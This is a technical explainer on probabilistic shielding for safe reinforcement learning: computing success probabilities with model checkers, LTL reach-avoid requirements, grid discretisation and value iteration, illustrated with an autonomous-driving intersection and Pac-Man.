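# Probabilistic model checking as a safety test of actions before reinforcement learning

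## What is computed, and where the method came from

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring higher rewards. Some of the trials can do harm, and a probabilistic model checker can help to rule those out beforehand. The checker is a program that computes the probability that a model satisfies a formally stated requirement. Given a model of the agent's surroundings, it calculates how likely a safe outcome still is after each action in each situation. The agent then chooses only among actions for which this probability is high enough, both while it is learning and afterwards.

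In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019), a car learns to turn left at an intersection without traffic lights. Another car may arrive from the left or the right, and a pedestrian may cross at any of three crosswalks. The other driver may stop for the pedestrian, which changes what the learning car can safely do. At every step, the learning car picks one of four accelerations: hard braking (−4 m/s²), moderate braking (−2 m/s²), constant speed, or speeding up (2 m/s²). Before training, it doesn't know which of these would lead to a collision, so the problem is to decide which ones it may try.

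No fixed answer works, because speeding up is harmless while the nearest car is far off but a bad idea a few seconds later, and a car that always brakes never gets across. Working out the answer for each situation requires a model.

### The model and the learner

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and, for every state and action, the probabilities of the next state. These probabilities form the transition model. At the intersection, a state contains the positions and speeds of the car, the other car and the pedestrian. In the model of Bouton and colleagues, the pedestrian walks at 1 m/s with a random variation of up to 1 m/s either way, and the other car follows simple driving rules with random noise on its acceleration. The next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action, so the state has to include anything about the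 past that matters.

A state-action pair is a state and an action available in it, such as "this snapshot, and speed up". A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each step, and the goal is to find a policy that makes the total reward large.

Q-learning, the learning method that matters most here, keeps an estimate Q(s,a) for each state-action pair: the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. After each step, in which the agent received reward r and landed in state s′, it corrects the estimate:

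Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, which is below 1 in the cases treated here, gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network stores the estimates instead (deep Q-learning). To gather experience, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one, which can make an untrained car speed up in front of a truck.

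When the whole MDP is known and small enough, one can calculate the best policy directly, without learning. Learning is useful when the MDP is known but too large for that calculation. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, give the example of the arcade game Pac-Man, where a full model must record which dots the player has already eaten and has roughly 10^50 states. Whether a ghost catches the player does not depend on the dots, and leaving them out reduces the model to about 10^12 states. That is still a huge number, but the calculation is feasible if it is split into pieces. The checker therefore uses a smaller model containing only the safety-relevant facts, and the learner deals with everything else.

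### The success probability

The requirement for the car is to reach the far side without first hitting anyone. Requirements of this kind, to reach a goal state without first entering a bad one, are reach-avoid requirements. For each state-action pair the checker computes the success probability:

P_S(s,a) = the maximum, over all policies π, of the probability that the car reaches the goal without a collision, if it takes action a in state s and follows π from then on

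P_S is a maximum over the ways the car could drive after an action. If P_S is 0.9995 for speeding up in some state, at least one way of driving from there brings the car across unharmed in 9,995 cases out of 10,000. P_S does not measure whether the car will drive that way.

Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*, use this probability to test actions. They fix a safety threshold λ, and the permitted actions in state s are those with P_S(s,a) > λ. If no action passes, a fallback policy takes the one with the highest success probability, however low. Before training starts, the checker computes the whole table of P_S by value iteration, a method of repeated updates, so each later test only requires a table lookup.

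Bouton and colleagues call P_S(s,a) analogous to Q(s,a) in the intersection paper. Both are values for a state-action pair, assuming good choices after the first action. The best achievable Q equals P_S if the agent gets a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 for anything else, a collision ends the run, and γ is 1, because the expected total reward is then the probability of arriving safely.

With γ below 1, Q-values and success probabilities can rank actions differently. Suppose the car can take a tight gap now, which gets it across in 20 steps with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a crash, or wait for a better gap, which takes 60 steps and succeeds with probability 0.999. Waiting is more likely to succeed, but with γ = 0.95 the discounted values are 0.9 × 0.95^20 ≈ 0.32 for the tight gap and 0.999 × 0.95^60 ≈ 0.05 for waiting, so Q favours the tight gap by a factor of about seven. The agent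 has correctly learned a quantity that rewards speed. Its designers wanted speed, but not at a 10% risk of a crash.

With a threshold of 0.99, the tight gap fails, waiting passes, and the agent uses Q to pick the fastest remaining option. One drawback of this method is that the checker computes P_S as if the agent will make the safest choices after the first action, while the agent learns Q for the most rewarding choices and follows Q wherever it has permitted actions to choose from. (A later section covers the effect on the risk over a whole run.) *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) takes a subtler consequence from the older theory of constrained MDPs. If the reward is discounted and the limit on the risk of a whole run is not, the best policy within the limit may have to depend on the past, and a policy based only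 on the present state can do worse.

### Why not simply punish collisions?

The more common remedy is to leave every action available and subtract a penalty from the reward when the car crashes. In the invented case above, suppose the penalty is C and the crash happens at the step at which the car would otherwise have arrived. With γ = 0.95, waiting has the higher expected return only if C exceeds about 7.7 times the reward for arriving. With γ = 0.99, about 2.3 times is enough, although the risks are the same. A given penalty therefore doesn't correspond to a particular level of risk, because its effect depends on the discount factor and on how long the safe route takes, and both vary from one situation to the next. A threshold on P_S at least has a meaning that can be stated in advance.

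Bouton and colleagues trained ordinary agents at their intersection with a reward of 1 for arriving, a small penalty for each step, and collision penalties between −1 and −5. Among the agents that crossed at least as fast as a car choosing at random among the permitted actions, the one trained with a collision penalty of −1.5 was the safest. With a penalty of −5, the car stayed where it was. This is a sensible response to that reward, since a car that never moves avoids the collision penalty, but it also never crosses the intersection.

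Some requirements cannot be translated into a reward, or there is no obvious way to do it. In *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies* (2017), Mason, Calinescu and colleagues consider a robot that must return safely with probability at least 0.75 and otherwise collect as many flags as it can. If it were as safe as possible, it would bring back too few flags for its owners. An agent that maximises its reward has no natural way to keep one quantity above a threshold while increasing another. Jansen and colleagues add that changing rewards risks side effects and can hide bugs.

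A penalty also affects the agent's estimates only after the agent has crashed, or at least been at risk of crashing. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) points out that even an agent acting on its best current knowledge is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions. How much crashes in training matter depends on where the training happens. In both of the 2019 driving papers, the agent trained in a simulator, where a crash does no harm. The benefits there are that the restriction still applies to the finished policy and that the reward is simpler. In the scene-decomposition paper, Bouton and colleagues could drop the collision term and give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

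Penalties have one advantage in that they need no model. The success probability is only as good as the transition model used to compute it, so if the model leaves out cyclists, the table of P_S will not protect them. The test in this form is of little use to someone who cannot write down even a rough model of the dangers.

One could also train first and verify the policy afterwards. This checks the policy that will drive the car, but it does not make training safer, and Bouton and colleagues note that finding a fault means starting over.

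### Where the idea came from

Mason and colleagues already had most of the components in 2017: an MDP, a probabilistic model checker, and a learner that may explore only what the checker has approved. But they checked entire policies rather than individual actions. Their robot moves through a building in which cameras watch some of the doorways, and the mission ends if a camera spots it. They built a much coarser "abstract" MDP in which each room is one state and "go from room A to room B" is one action. The model checker identified policies for this coarse model that met the constraints, and the user picked one that balanced safety and collecting flags well. The learner then learned the detailed movements within the chosen policy.

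This fixes the route before learning begins, and the learner can only refine it. It also relies on the learner more than one might like, because the coarse model may assume that the robot passes through each doorway where the camera is least likely to detect it (a detection probability of 0.05 instead of 0.15 at one of the doorways), since a well-trained robot will find that spot. Mason and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that has not finished learning may break the constraints.

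The method's other source is the shield, which is any mechanism that restricts or replaces an agent's actions to keep it safe. Bloem and others proposed shields in 2015 for reactive systems, which respond continuously to outside inputs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied them to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Their shield acts either before the learner, by giving it a list of safe actions, or after it, by correcting any unsafe action it chooses. In both positions, the shield should interfere as little as possible.

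Alshiekh and colleagues use no probabilities in this shield. They treat safety as a game against the environment, in which the agent must avoid every state from which the environment could later force a violation. In their example of a car heading for a cliff, the shield has to step in at the last point from which the car can still stop, well before the edge. Any test of single actions must account for later consequences in this way, and the success probability does, because it covers everything that can happen after the action.

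In a game, the opponent may do anything the model allows. If a pedestrian has a one-in-a-million chance of leaping into the road, the shield must plan as though the pedestrian will. This caution is reasonable in exchange for an absolute guarantee when the world is deterministic or has only a few well-bounded dangers, but in traffic it can rule out every useful action. Bouton and colleagues warn that under high uncertainty every available action may violate a hard constraint, and Jansen and colleagues warn that there may be no policy that satisfies the constraint.

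Two groups replaced the game with probabilities at about the same time. In 2018, Jansen and colleagues circulated a first version of their method and Bouton's group presented theirs at a workshop. Jansen and colleagues say the two were developed independently. Their shield for Pac-Man covers the next ten steps, has no goal to reach, and compares the risk of each action with that of the safest action in the same state. The Bouton group's test for the car has no step limit, includes the goal, and compares each action with a fixed threshold λ. The scene-decomposition paper defines this test in terms of P_S(s,a), λ and a fallback.

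Hamel-De le Court and colleagues objected in 2025 that the Jansen group's approach carries no formal guarantee and may violate safety in practice. They proposed adding a running risk allowance to each state. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), Heck, Macák and colleagues then proved that no shield can both keep the risk of a whole run below a given limit and leave every safe policy unchanged, and they built shields that keep the risk within the limit. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents shields for agents that must learn the model as they go.

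## Stating the requirement and building the model

To compute a success probability, the model checker needs a machine-readable requirement and an MDP to check it on. Bouton and colleagues write their requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about how a sequence of states develops over time.

The building blocks are labels, which are true or false in each state. The intersection needs two of them. "Collision" is true when the car has hit another road user, and "goal" is true when the car has made its left turn and is 20 m from the intersection. Formulas combine labels using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and four operators for time:

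- X a: a is true in the next state.
- F a: a is true now or at some later time ("eventually").
- G a: a is true now and at all later times ("globally").
- a U b: b is true at some time, and a is true at every step before that ("until").

A formula is true or false of a whole run. Since the other road users move partly at random, the checker computes the probability that the formula is true. The full requirement is a formula plus a threshold for that probability. Bouton and colleagues give the example of G ¬collision with a threshold of 0.99, which means the probability of never colliding should be greater than 0.99.

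### "Never collide" and "don't collide before you arrive"

G ¬collision is an avoidance requirement. In their experiments, Bouton and colleagues instead used the reach-avoid requirement ¬collision U goal, with a threshold of 0.9999.

A car that never moves satisfies the avoidance requirement, G ¬collision, as long as nobody drives into it, because "collision" then stays false forever. It doesn't satisfy the reach-avoid requirement, ¬collision U goal, because the "until" operator (U) requires the car to reach the goal eventually.

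The car drives because Bouton and colleagues reward it for reaching the goal, not because of the reach-avoid requirement. The requirement is tested on one action at a time, and P_S assumes the best possible driving afterwards. Braking now usually leaves a good crossing available later, so P_S is high for braking, and it is just as high one step later. A car can therefore brake at every step, pass the test every time and never arrive.

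Including a goal in the requirement protects against dead ends. A delivery robot that enters a room whose door locks behind it may be safe there, but it won't deliver anything. Entering the room passes the test for an avoidance requirement but has a success probability of 0 under a reach-avoid requirement.

The choice also matters when the task is dangerous. Suppose that even the best possible crossing goes wrong once in 1,000 attempts, and λ is 0.9999. With the avoidance requirement, waiting passes the test and any action that commits the car to crossing fails it, so the car waits forever. With the reach-avoid requirement, no action passes, because waiting only postpones the same risk. If the fallback policy breaks the tie between waiting and going in favour of going, it then attempts the best crossing, at ten times the risk that the threshold was meant to allow. Neither outcome is obviously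 right. For a delivery van, being stranded is probably better than crashing in one of every 1,000 crossings, but the designer of an ambulance might prefer to accept that risk.

Reach-avoid requirements suit tasks with a definite end, if the checker's model can represent that end. Avoidance requirements suit tasks that go on indefinitely or whose goal would add too much detail to the model. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the reach-avoid form for agents that learn from a fixed dataset, and note that an avoidance formula would also work. Jansen and colleagues use an avoidance requirement for Pac-Man, but suggest adding the goal to the formula if avoidance alone restricts the agent too much and temporal logic can express the goal.

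### Requirements with several stages

Some requirements depend on what has already happened. Suppose the car must also halt at the stop line before it enters the intersection:

(¬inside U halted) ∧ (¬collision U goal)

Two cars can be at the same spot inside the intersection with the same speed, one having halted at the line and the other having rolled across it. Their states in the MDP are identical, but only the first can still satisfy the formula. A small automaton therefore runs alongside the MDP to keep track of progress. Four states are enough: "not yet halted", "halted", "done" and "failed". The automaton starts in "not yet halted" and reads the labels of each new MDP state. It moves to "halted" if the car halts at the line, or to "failed" if the car enters the intersection or collides before halting. From "halted" it moves to "done" when the car reaches the goal, or to "failed" if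 there is a collision. It never leaves "done" or "failed".

The checker then works on a combined MDP, called the product, in which each state is a pair (s,q) of a model state s and an automaton state q. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017) gives the rule for its transition probabilities:

P((s,q), a, (s′,q′)) = P(s,a,s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

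Here L(s′) is the set of labels that are true in s′, and δ is the automaton's transition rule. The automaton adds no randomness, since q and the new labels determine q′. Checking the complicated requirement now means computing the highest probability of reaching a pair with q = "done", which is a reachability problem. The automaton makes the model larger, with up to four times as many states in this example. The agent also has to run the automaton while it drives, because it needs to know q to find the right entry in the table.

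No single state completes a requirement like "return to the charging station again and again" (G F charging), so the checker looks for end components, which are groups of states that the agent can stay inside forever. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) explains that once the agent is inside an end component, some strategy keeps it there and visits every state-action pair in it infinitely often, with probability 1. If those visits satisfy the formula, the end component is "accepting", and an agent that reaches it can satisfy the requirement with probability 1. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) gives the general result. Every LTL formula has a matching Rabin automaton, which specifies what must happen infinitely often and what must not, and the highest probability of satisfying the formula equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting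 end component of the product.

Users rarely have to build any of this by hand, since the model checkers PRISM and Storm both accept LTL formulas for MDPs, according to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024). For tasks that end in finite time, *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems* (2020) uses a version of LTL for finite sequences, in which a run succeeds as soon as some initial part of it satisfies the formula.

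The two basic driving requirements do not need an automaton. For ¬collision U goal, the checker treats collisions as final states and computes the highest probability of reaching the goal. For G ¬collision, it computes the lowest probability of ever reaching a collision and subtracts it from 1.

### How far ahead to look

Jansen and colleagues repeat their check for every decision Pac-Man makes, so it always covers the next ten steps. Bouton and colleagues set no step limit.

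Jansen and colleagues look only ten steps ahead, partly because small risks add up over time. If even the safest action carries a 0.1% risk at every step, the total risk is about 1% over 10 steps, 63% over 1,000 and more than 99.99% over 10,000. With no limit on the number of steps, the risk is 100% whatever the agent does now, so the test can't be used to distinguish a careful action from a reckless one. They point out that the long-run probability of a violation is often 100%. They add that errors in a learned model accumulate as the horizon grows, and that a limit lets them leave most of the model out of each calculation.

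The risk in the left turn doesn't keep growing, because the task ends when the car reaches the goal and nothing after that counts against it. A step limit would do harm here because it would impose a deadline, such as "reach the goal within ten steps". With another car and a pedestrian around, the trained car of Bouton and colleagues needed about 28 steps on average, so at the start hardly any action would have a chance of meeting that deadline. An unlimited horizon therefore suits a reach-avoid requirement, and a limited one often suits avoidance. But Heck and colleagues define safety as avoidance with no fixed horizon, which makes sense if runs end or if the agent can get somewhere permanently safe.

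A check with a short horizon can miss an accident because the accident may become unavoidable long before it happens. Suppose the car is driving at 8 m/s towards a pedestrian who has stopped on the crosswalk, and each step takes 0.1 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 2 seconds (20 steps) and 8 m to stop. At a distance of 8.5 m, it can still stop if it brakes immediately. If it keeps its speed for one more step, only 7.7 m remain and it will hit the pedestrian. A ten-step check would permit this, because after one step at constant speed and nine steps of braking, the car has covered only about 6.4 m and has not yet reached the pedestrian.

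Jansen and colleagues similarly report that, against three or four ghosts, a ten-step horizon could not stop Pac-Man from being surrounded before he finished the game. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends, as a reference value, a horizon longer than the number of steps between any two neighbouring decision points. The car in the braking example makes a decision at every step, so it needs a longer horizon than that, at least as long as it takes to stop.

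Recent software lets the user choose whether to limit the number of steps. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that computes shields with a model checker based on Storm. Users write queries in the PRISM language. The query `Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]` returns the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps, and removing `<=15` removes the step limit.

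### What belongs in a state

A state has to contain everything that affects the probability of meeting the requirement. Including anything else adds computation without changing the answer.

In the driving model, all road users move along known paths, so a distance along the path replaces two map coordinates and a heading. The state contains these distances, the speeds, the other car's route or lane, and the pedestrian's crosswalk and direction (six combinations of three crosswalks and two directions). The other car can come from the left or the right and go straight or turn, and which of these four routes it takes determines whether its path crosses that of the learning car.

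The model also has to account for road users who haven't appeared yet, so Bouton and colleagues add a special value, "absent", for the other car and the pedestrian. In the intersection paper, an absent car or pedestrian appears at the next step with probability 0.7, at the start of a lane or at a crosswalk, with a random speed of up to 8 m/s. Without this value, an empty road would stay empty in the model, and the checker would classify pulling out as safe without accounting for road users who might appear.

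Other facts are missing from this state even though they may affect safety. The intersection paper assumes that the car always knows the other driver's route, although on a real road the driver may not have signalled. The checker in both papers also assumes that it knows every position and speed exactly. (A later section deals with noisy sensors.)

Leaving out rewards shrinks the model far more than any of this. Jansen and colleagues describe the surroundings as a graph. Agents move between its nodes, and tokens on its edges represent possible rewards, such as passengers for an autonomous taxi to pick up or dots for Pac-Man to eat. Each token is either present or gone, so every extra token doubles the number of states in the full model. The safety model contains only the positions of all the agents and whose turn it is to move. It has about 10^12 states instead of about 10^50, a reduction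 by a factor of 10^38, or roughly 126 doublings.

The model can leave out the tokens only if they have no effect on the danger. If eating a particular dot made the ghosts run away, the model would need to record whether that dot was still there. Likewise, a warehouse fork-lift truck might take longer to brake when carrying a package, and then its load would affect safety as well as reward.

The requirement also affects how many states the model needs. "Don't get caught" involves only positions, but "Don't get caught until all the dots are gone" is a reach-avoid requirement whose goal depends on every dot, so it would bring back all the discarded states. The car does not have this problem, because its goal is a place on the road and the state already contains the car's position. The smaller model is a practical reason to choose an avoidance requirement in Pac-Man, regardless of whether the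 check should also cover finishing the game.

The learner and the checker can use different states. In the driving papers, the neural network receives exact positions as map coordinates, while the checker uses a coarse grid. Pranger and Könighofer use the term "translation function" for the user-supplied code that turns each observation into a state of the safety model. A mistake in this function makes the agent look up the probability for the wrong situation, even if the model checking is correct.

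### How the other agents move

The learning car's movement is easy to model. It chooses one of its four accelerations, and its next position and speed follow by simple mechanics. There are several ways to model how everyone else behaves.

Bouton and colleagues write it down as rules. The other driver always yields to a crossing pedestrian and gives priority to other vehicles when turning left, using the time to collision to decide when to go. Otherwise the driver follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for keeping a sensible speed and distance. To turn these rules into probabilities, the intersection paper adds −1, 0 or 1 m/s² to the resulting acceleration, each with probability 1/3. The variation in the pedestrian's speed likewise takes one of three equally likely values. The scene-decomposition paper then multiplies the parts together:

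Pr(s′ | s, a) = P_ego(s′_ego | s_ego, a) · P_car(s′_car | s) · P_ped(s′_ped | s)

"Ego" is the learning car. With both other road users present and the intersection paper's noise, the other car has three possible accelerations and the pedestrian has three possible speeds, giving nine combinations, each with probability 1/9. The random parts are independent of each other, but P_car depends on the entire state s, including the pedestrian's position, which is how the model represents the driver yielding.

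This noise represents drivers who brake a little earlier or later than the rules prescribe. A variation of 1 m/s² hardly covers a driver who is looking at a phone and doesn't see the pedestrian at all. The scene-decomposition paper uses wider noise, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 m/s², but it still models variation around a driver who follows the rules. Bouton and colleagues say that the model must be conservative for the results to hold in the real world. The 0.7 probability of a new arrival is conservative in this sense, but the assumption that drivers yield to pedestrians is not.

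Jansen and colleagues count instead. They watch each ghost in small mazes and record how often it takes each exit from a junction. Counting separately for every possible position of Pac-Man would take far too much data, so they divide the maze into zones as seen from the ghost, such as near or far and north or south. If a ghost took the left exit in 60 out of 100 cases with Pac-Man nearby to the west, the model gives that exit a probability of 0.6 whenever Pac-Man is in that zone. The counts carry over to larger mazes because they don't refer to exact positions. This relies on the assumption that the ghost behaves alike throughout a zone, and on having enough observations. (How to deal with errors in estimated probabilities is the subject of a later section.)

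A more cautious model assigns no probabilities to the other agents' moves and treats those agents as opponents, as in the game-based shield of Alshiekh and colleagues. TempestPy also accepts models in which opponents always make the worst move for the learner while other events, such as slipping on a wet floor, remain random.

### Putting the road on a grid

Positions and speeds are continuous, and the checker needs a finite list of states. Bouton and colleagues therefore use a grid with steps of 2 m for positions and 2 m/s for speeds (in the intersection paper, 1 m/s for the pedestrian's speed). That paper gives the following numbers of states:

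| Road user | States |
|---|---|
| Learning car | 204 |
| Other car | 793 |
| Pedestrian | 145 |
| All three together | 204 × 793 × 145 = 23,456,940 |

The numbers 793 and 145 are one more than 792 and 144 respectively, presumably because of the extra value "absent". With four actions per state, the complete table of success probabilities has about 94 million entries, which fits in the memory of an ordinary computer.

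Instead of computing this table, the intersection paper solved one model with only the other car (204 × 793 = 161,772 states) and one with only the pedestrian (204 × 145 = 29,580 states), and permitted only actions that passed in both. The scene-decomposition paper solved the joint model, with about 23 million states, because that model can represent a driver who slows down for a pedestrian and so gives the learning car a chance to go.

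A finer grid quickly requires too much computation. Halving the steps for position and speed gives each road user about four times as many states, and the joint model about 64 times as many, or 1.5 billion. Adding another car at the present resolution would increase the total even more, by a factor of 793.

The grid also makes movement awkward to represent. If a step takes 0.1 seconds, a car at 2 m/s moves 0.2 m, a tenth of the distance to the next grid point. Rounding to the nearest point at every step would keep the car where it started. A common remedy is to split the probability between neighbouring points, so that the car stays at its point with probability 0.9 and moves to the next one with probability 0.1. The car then covers the right distance on average, but a predictable movement has become random, which is one source of error.

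Another source of error is the lookup. A real car is almost never exactly on a grid point, so Bouton and colleagues estimate its success probability by multilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the values at the surrounding grid points s_i:

P_S(s,a) ≈ Σ w_i · P_S(s_i,a)

The weights w_i add up to 1, and nearer points get more weight. For example, a car at 4.5 m is a quarter of the way from 4 m to 6 m, so its position weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Its speed of 3 m/s is halfway between 2 and 4 m/s, so its speed weights are both 0.5. Multiplying the position and speed weights gives the four surrounding points weights of 0.375, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.125. Doing this for three road users at once involves up to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 points.

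The average is accurate where the success probability changes gradually, but not near a point of no return. The car from the braking example, driving at 8 m/s, can avoid the pedestrian from 8 m away but not from any closer. Suppose the table correctly contains 1 for hard braking at 8 m and 0 at 6 m. At 7.9 m, interpolation gives 0.95, although the true value is 0.

A stricter threshold reduces this problem. With λ = 0.9, every position beyond 7.8 m passes, so there is a 20 cm zone in which an action passes the test but is certain to cause a collision. This zone shrinks to 2 cm with λ = 0.99 and to 0.2 mm with λ = 0.9999, because an action then passes only if nearly all the weight lies on safe grid points.

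If interpolation and discretisation together overstate the success probability by at most e, an action whose estimated value exceeds λ + e has a true value above λ. Bouton and colleagues recommend adding the error to the threshold for this reason. But probabilities cannot exceed 1, so this works only if e is smaller than 1 − λ. For a true success probability of 0.9999, the error has to stay below 0.0001, and a 2 m grid is far less accurate than that near a point of no return. Bouton and colleagues give no figure for e. Their simulations had no collisions, which suggests that the errors had little effect at this intersection, but the threshold of 0.9999 is not a proven bound for the continuous road.

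### Checking only what is within reach

Even without the dots, Pac-Man's 10^12 states are about 40,000 times as many as the driving model has, and a single calculation over all of them is out of the question. The ten-step horizon makes it possible to divide the work. For each decision, Jansen and colleagues build a small model containing only the states that Pac-Man and the ghosts can reach within ten steps, and check that. These models have roughly a million states each. A ghost too far away to reach Pac-Man in time can be ignored, and they check the remaining ghosts one at a time. (A later section discusses what splitting the problem by agent leaves out.)

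Jansen and colleagues prove that withholding actions in one state doesn't change the minimal risk in another. The minimal risk is the risk when the agent takes the safest action in every state, and their shield always leaves that action available. The calculations can therefore run in any order, or in parallel.

For a 9 × 7 maze with one ghost, this took 5,912 runs of the model checker and just under ten minutes on a single processor core. For a 27 × 25 maze with four ghosts, it took 269,426 runs and about five and a half hours. The designer can also restrict the checks to where they matter. In a warehouse with several fork-lift trucks, Jansen and colleagues shielded only the two to eight crossings closest to the exit, where all the trucks have to pass, and found that shielding more crossings made little difference.

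The same method doesn't work for an unlimited horizon, because almost every state may be reachable eventually. The scene-decomposition paper therefore computes its whole table at once, using parallel value iteration, which is one reason its model contains only three road users. Software can also limit the model's size. As of June 2026, TempestPy stores every state individually, which according to Pranger and Könighofer restricts it to small state spaces. They plan to add symbolic methods, which represent many states together.

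The checker can also postpone the calculation until the agent needs it. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020), the agent makes decisions only at certain points, such as the junctions at the ends of corridors. While the agent travels down a corridor, the checker builds the small model for the next junction and works out which actions to block there. This avoids preparing for situations that never come up, but the check may not finish before the agent has to decide. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* therefore limits the method to settings where the agent can wait, or do something similar, until the analysis is complete. It recommends the method where the average time between decisions is longer than the average time for a check.

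## Computing the probability for every state-action pair

With a finite model and a formula in place, the model checker fills in a table with one success probability for each state-action pair. For a reach-avoid requirement, the entries have to satisfy this equation:

P_S(s,a) = Σ Pr(s′ | s,a) · V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. V(s′) is the highest success probability that the agent can still achieve from s′:

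- V(s′) = 1 if s′ is a goal state.
- V(s′) = 0 if s′ is a bad state.
- V(s′) = max P_S(s′,a′) in every other state, where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′.

If an action leads to the goal with probability 0.6, and otherwise to a state where the best action succeeds with probability 0.5, it scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The checker can't always work backwards from the goal like this. For example, a car that waits may end up in the same state again, and then V(s) depends on itself.

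P_S is a maximum over all policies, including those that choose actions at random or based on the whole past. The equations only compare single actions, but they still give the correct maximum because some policy with one fixed action per state always achieves it, a standard result that *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) restates. This result depends on having no step limit. With a limit, the best action also depends on the number of steps left. For example, a car with one step left may have to take a gap that it would otherwise let pass.

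### Value iteration, line by line

Bouton and colleagues solve the equations by value iteration. Their algorithm amounts to four steps:

1. Set P(s,a) to 1 for every action in a goal state, and to 0 for every other pair.
2. For every pair (s,a), compute Σ Pr(s′ | s,a) · max P(s′,a′) from the present values.
3. Replace all the old values with the new ones.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the values converge.

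Step 2 resembles the Q-learning update, but Q-learning uses one observed next state at a time and moves its estimate part of the way toward the value calculated from that state. Here the transition model gives all the next states and their probabilities, so the checker can compute the average directly and needs no learning rate.

Updating every state-action pair can give the wrong probabilities, because it includes the pairs in goal states. Suppose the model lets the car drive on from the goal into the next street, which is not a goal state. The first round then overwrites the goal's value of 1 with the next street's value of 0. After k rounds, the table contains the highest probability of being in a goal state at exactly step k. If the car never returns to a goal state, every entry ends up at 0.

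The goal states therefore have to be absorbing, meaning that every action in them leads back to the same state with probability 1, so the update gives 1 every time. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) states this assumption explicitly. Bad states must also be absorbing, or the table would count a car that crashes and then drives on to the goal as a success. A programmer can instead leave goal and bad states out of step 2 and keep their values at 1 and 0.

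When goals are absorbing, the value after k rounds is the highest probability of reaching the goal safely within k steps. Stopping after k rounds is therefore the same as imposing a deadline of k steps.

### A crossing worked by hand

Take a car at a crosswalk, with two ordinary states and two actions:

| State | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| s0: pedestrian present | go | goal 0.9, crash 0.1 |
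| s0: pedestrian present | wait | s0 0.5, s1 0.5 |
| s1: clear | go | goal 0.999, crash 0.001 |
| s1: clear | wait | s1 0.7, s0 0.3 |

The best plan is to wait until the crosswalk is clear and then go. Since it will clear eventually, this plan succeeds with probability 0.999 from either state.

In round 1, only "go" can reach the goal, so V(s0) = 0.9 and V(s1) = 0.999. In round 2, "wait" in s0 gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999 = 0.9495, which beats "go". "Wait" in s1 gets 0.7 × 0.999 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.9693, which doesn't. The two "go" entries never change after round 1, and V(s1) stays at 0.999. The rest develops as follows:

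| Round | "wait" in s0 | "wait" in s1 | V(s0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9495 | 0.9693 | 0.9495 |
| 3 | 0.97425 | 0.98415 | 0.97425 |
| 4 | 0.986625 | 0.991575 | 0.986625 |
| 5 | 0.9928 | 0.9953 | 0.9928 |
| limit | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

From round 2 on, the new V(s0) is half the old one plus 0.4995, so its distance from 0.999 halves every round.

Suppose the threshold λ is 0.99 and the checker stops after four rounds. In s0, "wait" has a computed probability of 0.986625 and fails, although its true success probability is 0.999. "Go" correctly fails too, so no action in s0 passes. The fallback policy then picks the action with the highest value, which happens to be "wait", so the error does no harm. If the checker stops after three rounds instead, "wait" in s1 has 0.98415 and fails while "go" passes. This error does restrict the agent, which has to go as soon as the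 crosswalk is clear, even if waiting a moment longer would earn it more reward.

### When to stop

The iteration usually stops when no value changes by more than a small tolerance from one round to the next. This works well at the crossing, where the last change in V(s0) is always as large as the remaining error. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ therefore stops the iteration after 18 rounds, with an error below 10⁻⁶.

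It works much less well if the pedestrian is slow. Suppose that "wait" in s0 leads to s1 with probability 0.001 instead of 0.5, and otherwise back to s0. The right answer is still 0.999, because the car can wait indefinitely. But V(s0) now rises from 0.9 by only 0.000099 in the next round, so a checker with a tolerance of 0.0001 stops almost immediately and reports about 0.900. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ it reaches about 0.998, an error a thousand times as large as the tolerance. Models with short time steps, such as a tenth of a second, are prone to this problem because very little changes in each step.

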